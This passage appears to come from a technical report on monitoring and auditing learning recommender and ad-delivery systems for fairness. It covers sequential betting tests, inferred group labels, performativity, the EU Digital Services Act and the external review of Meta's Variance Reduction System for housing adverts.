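weight = π(a₁)/p(a₁) × π(a₂)/p(a₂) × … × π(a_T)/p(a_T)

Suppose the candidate policy picks each of two options half the time, while the logged policy picked them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. Each additional visit then multiplies the effective sample size by 0.19. Starting from 10,000 users, it falls to 1,900 after one visit, 361 after two, 69 after three and between two and three after five. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) calls the corresponding exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon" and reduces it by leaving situations in which the choice hardly matters out of the weights. Another common remedy weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, but *Understanding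 the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance.

An auditor can estimate slow influence from logs while the learning policy is still similar to the certified one, but not once it has drifted far from it. When the news app's bandit starts, it shows calm posts 95% of the time. After ten visits, 60% of users have seen only calm posts, so their histories show how the certified policy would have treated them. Once the bandit has switched to provocative posts, only one new user in 8,000 sees calm posts on all of the first three visits.

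Simulated users could fill in the missing histories, but their reactions may be very inaccurate. *UserArena* (2026) compared eight simulators with a live test of two ranking policies. The best reproduced 71% of the real effect on clicks, and the others ranged from 0.4% to 215%. Keeping a group of real users on the certified policy avoids this problem. Holding back 1% of the job site's visitors in this way loses about as many clicks as exploring at 0.5%. For a single-visit comparison, it gives only half as many effective records in the north, but that number does not shrink with each visit added to the comparison.

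## Monitoring a policy while it changes

An auditor who estimates the job site's gap from last month's log learns of it a month late. A monitor measures the gap as visitors arrive and raises an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. But it checks the data repeatedly, and each check is another chance for random variation to trigger a false alarm.

Suppose the site treats groups A and B identically, and its engineers test each day's visitors for a gap at the usual 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is

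1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

If an auditor runs independent daily tests on an unchanged model at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 99% after 90 days. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that anyone who keeps repeating such a test will eventually get a false alarm. Engineers who get one every three weeks or so will probably stop investigating them.

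Auditors could make each test stricter than the last, for instance by starting with a permitted false-alarm rate of 2.5% and halving it every time. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% however long the monitoring lasts. But by the tenth test the permitted rate is about 0.005%, so a moderate gap could go unnoticed. An anytime-valid test avoids this problem because its false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit however often auditors check the results.

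### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build such a test from a gambling game. An imaginary gambler suspects that the site favours group A and bets on it, one pair of visitors at a time:

1. The monitor takes one visitor from group A and one from group B who arrived under the same version of the policy.
2. It sets D to +1 if only A's visitor sees H, −1 if only B's visitor does, and 0 otherwise.
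3. It multiplies the gambler's stake by 1 + λD. Here λ (lambda) is the share of the stake at risk, which the monitor fixes before it sees the pair's result.
4. It raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value.

If both groups have the same chance of seeing H, then D is as likely to be +1 as −1, and the stake stays the same on average. If 1,000 gamblers making such bets each start with $1 and stop as soon as they have $20, their average holding stays at $1, so on average no more than 50 of them can ever reach $20. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% for as long as the monitor runs. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is 1/α.

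Under the settled policy, A's visitor sees H with probability 0.77 and B's visitor misses it with probability 0.77. D is therefore +1 in 59.3% of pairs (0.77 × 0.77) and −1 in 5.3% (0.23 × 0.23). With λ = 0.5, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.593 × ln 1.5 + 0.053 × ln 0.5 = 0.204

per pair. Reaching 20 times the starting stake takes growth of ln 20, or 3.0, so the alarm comes after about 15 pairs. The table gives the same calculation for smaller gaps, centred on a 50% chance of seeing H.

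| True gap | Pairs needed with λ = 0.5 | Pairs needed with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 54 points | 15 | 59 |
| 20 points | 85 | 172 |
| 5 points | The stake usually shrinks | 1,200 |

Large bets detect large gaps quickly but lose money on small ones. Since nobody knows the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues adjust λ after each pair, using only the results so far. Being able to stop at any time also requires more pairs. A single test on a sample fixed in advance would need only about 800 to detect the five-point gap.

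A gambler who bets only on A will miss a gap in favour of B. The monitor can split the stake in half, bet one half on A and the other on B, and raise the alarm when either half has grown 40-fold. Detecting the full gap then takes about 18 pairs.

It can also allow for a tolerated gap, ε, by multiplying the stake by 1 + λ(D − ε). The number of pairs needed then depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 1,200 pairs, while detecting a six-point gap takes about 30,000.

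### Why a changing policy does not break the test

The guarantee requires only that each bet is fair when the gambler makes it. Suppose the site shows everyone H with probability 0.5 this week and 0.95 next week. Both groups' chances jump, but they stay equal within every pair, so the stake still doesn't grow on average. This holds whether the change came from learning, a new release or a different mix of visitors.

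Many ordinary tests assume that the data could have arrived in any order, which is false if the policy changes. In one experiment on US census data, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. They compared betting with a standard test repeated on successive batches. Without a correction for repetition, the standard test raised far too many false alarms. Even with the halving correction, its false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10%, the highest limit they set. Betting kept the false-alarm rate within the set limit and usually detected the unfair model sooner.

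The test can still miss a brief gap and be slow to catch one that opens late. If the job site runs its certified policy for 1,000 pairs and the monitor keeps λ at 0.5, the stake typically shrinks to almost nothing. When the full gap then opens, the stake takes about 370 pairs instead of 15 to recover and reach the threshold.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler at every step and adding up all the stakes. The running total, M, is easy to update:

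new M = (1 + λD) × (old M + 1)

Old losses no longer matter because some gambler has always just started, but the guarantee is weaker. A monitor that always stays sensitive to new gaps will eventually raise a false alarm, and the threshold controls only how long that takes on average. If the job site collects 1,000 pairs a day and sets the threshold at 100,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 days. The monitor will typically detect the full gap within 57 pairs of its opening, and a five-point gap within five days if λ is 0.1.

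Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. Published tests on fairness are rarer. *KAISEN* (2026) applies an older change-detection method to gaps between groups of patients, and calls this an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

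### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

All of this requires knowing each visitor's group, which the job site does not record. The site could ask visitors, but few may answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity.

On the job site, 6% of visitors would still supply about 3,000 pairs a day. The bigger problem is who answers. Suppose northerners are four times as likely to answer as southerners. Among those who answer, 94% of group A and 50% of group B then live in the north, and the measured gap is

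(0.94 − 0.50) × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.40

instead of 0.54. Counting each southern answer four times corrects this, and the betting test allows such weights if the bets are smaller. But the site has to know how likely each kind of visitor is to answer. LinkedIn tried to correct for self-selection and got the direction of the bias right, but found its size hard to pin down.

The other option is to infer people's groups. The simplest method on the job site would label every northerner A and every southerner B, which is right for 80% of visitors. The measured gap is then the difference between the districts:

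0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90

The estimated gap is 90 points, but the true gap is 54. The method overstates it because its mistakes follow region. The members of group B it labels A are northerners, who mostly see H, and the members of A it labels B are southerners, who mostly don't, so the mistakes usually move people into the group whose typical treatment they share.

Now suppose a different method, perhaps one that uses first names, is also right for 80% of each group, but its errors have nothing to do with district. Each labelled group is then a mixture, and the shares who see H are:

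labelled A: 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.662

labelled B: 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.338

The measured gap is 32 points. Two labels with the same accuracy therefore give errors in opposite directions, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a label is suitable for an audit. The second error would also delay the alarm, because a true five-point gap would look like three points and take about 3,300 pairs to detect instead of 1,200.

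*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains the exaggeration with a similar example, in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. It proposes using probabilities instead of labels. On the job site, each northerner would count as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B, and each southerner the other way round. This gives the true gap exactly, because the site treats everyone in a district alike. The estimate is wrong if the groups are also treated differently within a district. Suppose the site also used browsing history, so that A's chance of seeing H was 10 points higher than B's in each district, while the district averages stayed the same. The true gap would be 60 points, but the estimate would still be 54.

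Chen and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they compared applicants' stated race with race inferred from location in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Fixed labels exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while probabilities understated them. This matters in court cases as well as in research, since a US regulator had used probabilities inferred from surnames and addresses to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found that inferred race can make disparities in car insurance prices look smaller or larger than they are, even if most of the labels are right.

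LinkedIn estimates the probability of a member's race from surname and location and combines these estimates with members' own answers. Meta also relies on inferred race to monitor its housing adverts. At LinkedIn, one team holds the race estimates and the product team holds the results of the system under test. They exchange encrypted data, and only the totals are decrypted. This protects members' privacy but does not remove the bias in the estimates.

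### When the system affects the outcomes that judge it

A monitor can also mislead if the system changes the outcomes it predicts, an effect researchers call performativity. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, study software that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who see the prediction may book an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return.

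Suppose the software rates 100 patients as safe to send home without an appointment, but 20 of them would return. If doctors spot 10 of those 20 and book them appointments, the record shows 10 returns among the other 90 patients. A monitor that relied on the record alone would put the error rate at 11% instead of 20%, and could miss a serious fault.

If doctors' choices depend only on recorded facts, the monitor can weight each patient using the probability of the treatment they got, much as the job site weights its log. But nobody can verify that condition from the record. Randomizing some appointments avoids the assumption but interferes with care.

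Feng and colleagues compared three things that a monitor could check:

- The software's predictions are right often enough on average.
- They are right often enough within each of several chosen subgroups.
- The predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks for any kind of patient.

In simulations of twelve kinds of sudden decline, the monitor that ignored performativity was the fastest when the whole population changed but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the monitors that allowed for performativity, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting a decline. Their results are less noisy because they don't need to divide by small treatment probabilities. However, their alarms are harder to interpret, because a small subgroup's predictions may have been wrong from the start. Randomizing treatment sped up detection when the decline affected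 the minority of patients who got appointments, but slowed it down when the decline affected the others.

In the news app, performativity could hide the harm completely, because clicks rise as users get hooked and a learner that keeps updating will predict those clicks well. A monitor should therefore compare users' behaviour with the certified model's original predictions. That model predicts 0.4 clicks per showing of a provocative post, and the bandit starts to favour such posts when the rate reaches 0.5. A betting test would need only about 150 showings to detect a rise to that level. A news event could cause the same rise, so the engineers would still need a held-back group to find the reason.

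### Whether users would prefer someone else's recommendations

A gap in what people see may reflect what they want. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, therefore propose asking whether anyone would be better off with another user's recommendations. A system is "envy-free" if, for every pair of users m and n,

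value to m of n's recommendations ≤ value to m of m's own recommendations + ε

This comparison uses only m's preferences, so the auditor doesn't have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In a simulation with data from the music site Last.fm, forcing everyone to be equally satisfied cut users' total satisfaction by 10% and left 61% of them with recommendations that were noticeably worse for them than someone else's.

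An auditor can learn what a user would think of another person's recommendations only by showing the user some of them. The audit mixes recommendations from other people, called sources, into the user's normal feed and keeps a range of plausible values for the average reward the user gets from each source. It drops a source once it is clearly no more than ε better than the user's own feed, and reports envy if a source is clearly better. If the experiment risks lowering the user's average reward by more than an agreed fraction, the audit temporarily returns to normal recommendations.

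Comparing every user with every other would be impossible on a large platform, so Do and colleagues sample both the users to audit and the other people's policies to compare them with. With their settings, 41 users and 75 policies per user are enough, whether the platform has a thousand users or a billion. If the audit finds no envy, it certifies that at least 90% of users would each prefer at most a tenth of other people's recommendations to their own by more than ε. The audit is correct with a probability of at least 95%.

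Do and colleagues tested the audit on simulated users with tastes inferred from real film ratings and listening histories. While it ran, the audit made recommendations slightly worse if the system was already envy-free, but improved them if there was envy, because it found better recommendations. The guarantee assumes that policies and tastes stay fixed during the audit. Do and colleagues consider this reasonable when changes take weeks, but the assumption would not suit a system that updates every minute unless the auditor froze copies of the policies.

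If the auditor measured value in clicks, the job site would pass this audit despite its 54-point gap. Southerners click 4.99% of the time under their own policy and would click 4.81% of the time under the northern one. If the auditor counted only clicks on the higher-paid job, the figures would be 0.24% and 4.56%, and southerners would have good reason to envy northerners. But that difference of 4.32 percentage points would still fall within the tolerance of 0.05 that Do and colleagues used, which equals five percentage points of clicks. The audit would also find no envy in a hooked user of the news app towards users with a calm feed.

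### Auditing a model that its owner plans to replace

A betting test reacts to the policy that is already running. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask what an auditor can establish in advance when the owner plans to replace the model. The auditor gets a sample of the current model's decisions and a declared class of models from which the replacement will come. The auditor must then estimate the current gap between groups and find models in the class that would preserve it.

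The paper's "arbitrary" updates can replace the model with one of a completely different design, but the new model must belong to the declared class and keep the gap the same. The result therefore gives no assurance about a system whose gap changes as it learns. An auditor could use the result to list acceptable replacements.

For a class with a finite number of models, the sample needed to find one suitable replacement is roughly

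(18 / ε²) × ln(8 × number of models / δ)

where ε is the permitted error in the gap and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives about 46,500 decisions for a class of four policies, like the job site's, and 136,000 for a class of a million models. Extra models are cheap, but halving the permitted error quadruples the sample.

Most classes are infinite, so Ajarra and Basu measure their complexity by the SP dimension, which reflects how many different patterns of treatment across the groups a class can produce. SP stands for statistical parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions. The sample has to grow at least in proportion to SP dimension / ε². The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn, because many models that make different decisions treat the groups the same way. But if the VC dimension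 is infinite, no sample is large enough.

Large neural networks could require a prohibitive number of decisions, even though their VC dimension is finite. A class with an SP dimension of a million would need on the order of 400 million decisions for five-point precision. Finding every acceptable replacement rather than one is even harder, and generally intractable for infinite classes, so the experiments used random samples of models. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on US criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on school data. These tests started from a simple model, so they offer little evidence about systems the size of a modern recommender.

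Measuring the gap as it arises takes less work for a system that learns continuously. The betting test doesn't need a declared class, and it can detect a five-point gap with 1,200 pairs, whatever model produced the gap.

### Choosing measures and thresholds

Whether a model passes a fairness audit can depend on the measure used. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the gap was 32 points.

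Their audits, which allowed a gap of five points, also show how hard it is to decide borderline cases. With a gap of 17 points, the audit reached a verdict after about 200 decisions. With a gap of nine points, it took about 2,400, and over a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict after 4,000. A company should therefore decide beforehand what to do if a test is inconclusive, or it may treat the lack of a verdict as a pass.

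A monitor can test a legal standard directly. For the 80% rule, the job site could replace D with 0.8 × (1 if A's visitor sees H) − (1 if B's visitor does). The average of this quantity is above zero only if the rate at which B's visitors see H is below 80% of the rate for A's. With λ = 0.5, the settled policy would set off the alarm after about 21 pairs, while the policy with bounds of 0.66 and 0.95 on H would be within the rule.

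A good measure is also unaffected by changes that don't matter. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a credit-model monitor that responds when the model's risk scores no longer match which borrowers default, but not when defaults rise or fall across all borrowers, as they might in a recession. Some measures arrive too late to be much use, since a lender may wait years to learn who repaid.

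Monitoring many measures brings back the problem of repeated testing. If the job site tracked ten gaps, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40% or more. Raising each threshold from 20 to 200 brings that chance back to 5% and delays the detection of large gaps very little. The full gap would still take only about 26 pairs to detect.

### Who acts on an alarm

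In the hospital example, Feng and colleagues expect a quality assurance team to investigate each alarm and choose the remedy. The cause may be a fault in the data rather than the model, so automatic retraining could make matters worse. A company can decide in advance which alarms need an immediate response, as the Oralytics team did with its red, yellow and green alarms.

At least one person who receives the alarm should not be responsible for the product's revenue. In LinkedIn's system, the product team decrypts the final figures, so a company that copied the design would need a rule that the figures also go to someone outside that team. That person needs the authority to stop the learning and restore the certified policy without waiting for a diagnosis.

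On the job site, a delay in deciding how to respond would do far more harm than the delay in detecting a gap. With 1,000 pairs a day, the monitor detects the full gap in about 20 minutes. In that time, around 200 fewer members of group B see the higher-paid advert than would have under the certified policy. If the company then takes a week to decide what to do, the shortfall grows to about 95,000.

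## Audits from outside the company, and the monitoring of Meta's housing adverts

A company's own monitor does the public little good if the company sets a lax threshold or ignores the alarm. Outsiders can check for this, but what they can find depends on their access. That access ranges from only using the product as a customer would to reading the company's logs under a law or court order.

### What outsiders can find at each level of access

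Researchers with no special access can create test accounts, make each one behave in a set way and record what it is shown. On the job site, ten page loads from each district would normally be enough to expose the settled policy, because the northern account would see the higher-paid advert, H, nine or ten times and the southern one once or not at all. The researchers would still need population data to work out what this means for groups A and B. Test accounts are less useful for detecting influence. A script that clicks at a fixed rate doesn't change its behaviour in response to the news app, so it can show what the app offers people who like provocative posts, but not whether the app gave them that taste.

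A round of tests also covers only the policy running that day. If an auditor tests the job site for one day in every 90, an unfair policy that lasts 30 days has a one-in-three chance of running on a test day. Rounds are also hard to compare, because learning, a release or a change in the news may have altered the results. Accounts that run side by side avoid part of this problem, because outside events affect them all.

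For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 such tests between 30 April and 11 November 2024, using accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. They gave each account Republican or Democratic videos to watch, then recorded what TikTok recommended. Across about 394,000 videos, the Republican accounts got about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did. The difference appeared in all three states, so a quirk of one week or place is unlikely to explain it. But the figure averages over every version of the system that TikTok ran in those months, so an auditor looking for drift would have to compare the early tests with the late ones.

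Outsiders need only an advertiser's account to run paired adverts, the method behind the studies of skewed delivery on Facebook. Both adverts in a pair run at the same time, so an update during the test usually affects both and the comparison stays fair. The result still goes out of date quickly if the platform changes how it delivers adverts. The method also can't test a feed's ordinary posts, because an outsider can't pay for those to run in matched pairs.

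Donated data come from real users, who download their own history or install a browser extension that records what they see. This is the best outside method for detecting slow changes because it covers the time between an auditor's visits. In the news app, a panel of new users would show the share of provocative posts jumping from 5% to 95% at around the eleventh visit. But volunteers may not resemble other users, and some drop out, which can shift a panel's results even if the policy stays the same, so an auditor should follow the same people throughout. Donated records also lack propensities, so a southerner who saw the lower-paid advert, L, can't tell whether the site had given H a probability of 0.5 or 0.05.

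With internal data, an auditor can replay decisions, estimate what the certified policy would have done and run a betting test on each new pair of visitors. But the auditor still depends on the company. A right of access can't recover old policies that the company overwrote or propensities it never recorded. And if the company chooses which figures to hand over, the auditor may be checking only whether it calculated them correctly.

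### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders in the EU some of this access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks of their services, including their recommender systems, every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

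Under Article 37, each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors can demand relevant data and enter the premises, and they give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, they recommend changes, and the company has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it won't. A yearly audit has an advantage over a one-off assessment because the system is checked again. But auditors who come once a year can't examine every version of a recommender that updates by the minute, so they would do better to test whether the company's logs and alarms work.

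Article 40 lets regulators require a platform to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it. Researchers who study risks to the public can apply to a national regulator for internal data, under a procedure in force since 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if releasing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Article 40 also gives researchers access to data that are already public on a platform, which makes it easier to repeat a measurement often.

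Early enforcement suggests that researchers have difficulty getting even public data. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access to such data too burdensome for researchers. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. It turned to recommenders in February 2026, when it provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalized recommendations and features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. That case is about how TikTok designed the product, whereas showing that a recommender had drifted from acceptable to unacceptable would require measurements from both times.

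### The settlement over housing adverts

The most detailed public record of repeated checks on an advert system comes from the United States. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* summarizes a complaint, filed on 21 June 2022, which alleged that Meta's algorithms for choosing who sees housing adverts relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and gave up a tool for building advert audiences. It also agreed to develop a system to reduce disparities caused by its delivery algorithms.

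Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It works inside the auction that decides which advert a person sees. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta ranks the competing adverts:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score

Suppose a housing advert has a bid of $1, a 2% chance of getting a response from a viewer, and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 0.03, so it loses to a rival advert with a total of 0.032. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.034 and the housing advert wins.

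The system makes such adjustments while an advert is running:

1. Meta estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advert on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's "eligible ratio" is its share of all the adverts that this audience saw in that time.
2. Meta counts how often each group has seen the housing advert so far, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. A group's share of these showings is its "delivery ratio".
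3. Software compares the two ratios and decides whether to raise or lower the bid for the next potential viewer. It works from a numerical summary of that person and does not receive their sex or race directly.
4. The new bids change who sees the advert, and Meta measures the ratios again.

Meta's engineers trained the software in step 3 with reinforcement learning, so one learning system now corrects the output of another. The term "reinforcement learning" fits better here than at Kuaishou, because each adjustment changes the ratios that the next decision depends on. Advertisers do not see the adjustments or their cost.

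### The variance formula

In the settlement, "variance" does not have its usual statistical meaning. It is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible showings but men get 40% of an advert's showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of showings that Meta would have to move from women to men to make the ratios match. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

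The two groups on the job site are the same size, but under the settled policy group A gets 77% of H's showings and group B gets 23%, so the variance is 27%. Bounds of 0.66 and 0.95 on H would reduce the variance to 5.4%.

The settlement uses thresholds of 10% and 5%. For two groups of equal size, a variance of 10% means that one gets 60% of the showings and the other 40%. The second group's rate is then 67% of the first's, which would fail the 80% rule. A variance of 5% gives 82%, which would pass. The formula allows even larger disparities for small groups. If a group accounts for 10% of the eligible showings and never sees the advert, the variance can be as low as 10%, which is within the 10% threshold.

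The baseline can also change with how much each group uses Facebook. If one of two equal groups halved its use, its eligible ratio would fall from 50% to 33%, and an advert that gave it 33% of the showings would have a variance of zero. A changing baseline is reasonable if the aim is to correct the delivery of one advert. But if people in one group were leaving because Facebook served them badly, the variance would not show it.

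### Targets and results

The settlement sets targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing adverts that meet a threshold in a reporting period, usually four months. It doesn't require every advert to meet the threshold. Meta calculates coverage, and the consulting firm Guidehouse checks the result as an outside reviewer. The table shows adverts with more than 1,000 showings, using Guidehouse's first and third reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024).

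| Measure | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, September–December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta met every target, including slightly lower ones for all adverts with at least 300 showings. Its results improved over the year, but the targets rose faster. By the end of 2023, the margin by which Meta beat the race target at the 10% threshold had shrunk from 5 points to 1.3. More than one in six of the larger housing adverts still exceeded that threshold, as the targets allowed. Guidehouse verified compliance again for January to April 2024 and for May to August.

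A four-month average can hide a serious failure. Suppose Meta ran the same number of housing adverts each month, but a bad update cut coverage by race from 95% in the first three months to 45% in the fourth. The average would be 82.5%, above the 81.0% target, even though more than half of the last month's adverts had exceeded the threshold. Monthly figures would reveal the drop without giving the reviewer any more access.

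### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays the firm. For each housing advert, Meta gives Guidehouse the total showings by group for the eligible audience and the actual audience, along with its own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage from these totals. In the reports for early and late 2023, its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This rules out mistakes in the final calculation, but if Meta had counted the showings wrongly, both sets of figures would contain the same error.

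As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test adverts and received no information about costs. It did go beyond the totals in one way, by inventing a set of users and adverts, having Meta process them, and comparing the output with its own calculations. This tested how Meta's software measures variance, but not how Meta delivers adverts to real people.

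On the invented data, Guidehouse calculated an average variance of 5.0% without the privacy noise, and found that 54.2% of adverts were within the 5% threshold. Meta's version, with the noise, gave an average of 6.7% and put only 32.9% of adverts within the threshold. For one advert, the calculated variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data. Meta showed that the noise tends to raise variance, which makes its results look worse on average. This gives some reassurance about the totals, but the figure for an individual advert may be far from the true value.

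Guidehouse reports that Meta also found a fault in the live system while following up the results of the invented data. Meta's software normally requests a sample of 6,000 people to estimate the eligible audience. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about 10% of samples contained less than 75% of the people requested. Meta found the fault through this follow-up even though it had designed the software to raise an alert when more than 1% of a day's samples fell that far short.

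Guidehouse concluded that the fault did not change the outcome. More than 99.7% of samples still had at least 385 people, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, and the remaining samples could not have distorted the results enough to make Meta miss its targets. The argument from sample size is weak for the stricter measure, because a five-point margin is as large as the measure's 5% threshold. A full sample of 6,000 would have a margin of about 1.3 points. The fault would probably have gone unnoticed for longer if the reviewer had only repeated Meta's arithmetic.

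### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing adverts. One arises because the formula counts showings instead of people. If Meta showed an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would have equal shares of the showings and the variance could be zero. Counting reach, the number of different people who see the advert, would correct this.

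Coverage also counts every advert equally, whether it was shown a thousand times or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter from about 33,000 political adverts that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024, assuming that housing budgets vary similarly. The target of 81% for race allows 19% of adverts to miss the threshold. If Meta exempted the largest 19%, nearly 79% of all showings would escape correction, compared with 19% if it exempted adverts at random. Imana and colleagues calculated what the rules permit and do not claim that Meta exempts the largest adverts. The reviewer could check whether it does by comparing the sizes of adverts that meet the threshold with those that miss it.

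The third weakness is that a company can achieve equality by giving everyone less, which is known as levelling down. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) makes the same criticism. The job site could bring its variance to zero by setting H's probability to 0.05 in both the north and the south. Group A's chance of seeing H would fall from 77% to 5%, and group B's from 23% to 5%. A rule that the total number of showings must not fall would prevent this.

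### Testing the system with paired adverts

To test VRS in practice, Imana and colleagues bought adverts as ordinary customers. They ran each advert twice, once with the housing label, which should switch VRS on, and once without it. None was for housing, because Meta may reject a housing advert that lacks the label. There were six adverts, promoting a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They ran each on several audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records, which made 36 pairs. Each of the 72 runs lasted 24 hours on a budget of $20, so together they cost at most $1,440.

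VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

One step in the calculation favours VRS. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with VRS on, which meant those adverts were bound to look close to the baseline. But a separate check supports the estimate. About 43% of the people Meta matched to real accounts were Black, and Black users received 42% of the showings with VRS on.

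Adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a given number of people rose by 12%. The hair-product advert would normally go disproportionately to Black women. In four of its six pairs, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared. This is levelling down, although six pairs for one product can't show how common it is among real housing adverts. The two versions of each advert also ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition.

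The same method produced a more worrying result for jobs. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta chose to extend VRS to adverts for employment and credit. Meta's announcement, which TipRanks quotes, presents the system as the product of more than a year's collaboration with the Justice Department and as part of the company's longstanding work against discrimination. Imana and colleagues relabelled the hair-product advert to test the extension:

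| Label | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Under the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above 10%, so the voluntary version of Meta's correction did much less than the one with legal targets. The test was small, with one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that job adverts on Facebook may still be skewed despite the correction Meta has announced.

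### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to balance an audience. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used VRS, again in 36 pairs.

In the vast majority of comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group for the same money. The higher cost of VRS therefore comes from how Meta built it, since another method could reach a mixed audience for less. Advertisers can also understand a split budget, but they cannot see how VRS changes bids.

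The method has its own problems. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of viewers if one group costs more to reach, as women did in Lambrecht and Tucker's careers campaign. Most advertisers also don't know the race of people in their audience, and Facebook rejected the separate job campaigns that Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run for men and women. Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS. Imana and colleagues offer the method as evidence that something better than VRS is possible, not as a finished solution.

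They also recommend giving reviewers more power, for instance to run test adverts and, with privacy protections, to inspect the values Meta calculates in its auctions. Test adverts would suit a changing system because a reviewer could run the same few pairs every week and notice within days if the correction stopped working, without waiting for Meta's next report.

### The end of court oversight

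When Meta and the government agreed on the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight and regular reviews would continue until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether they ended on that date. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. A second page, the Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, also dates from January 2025.

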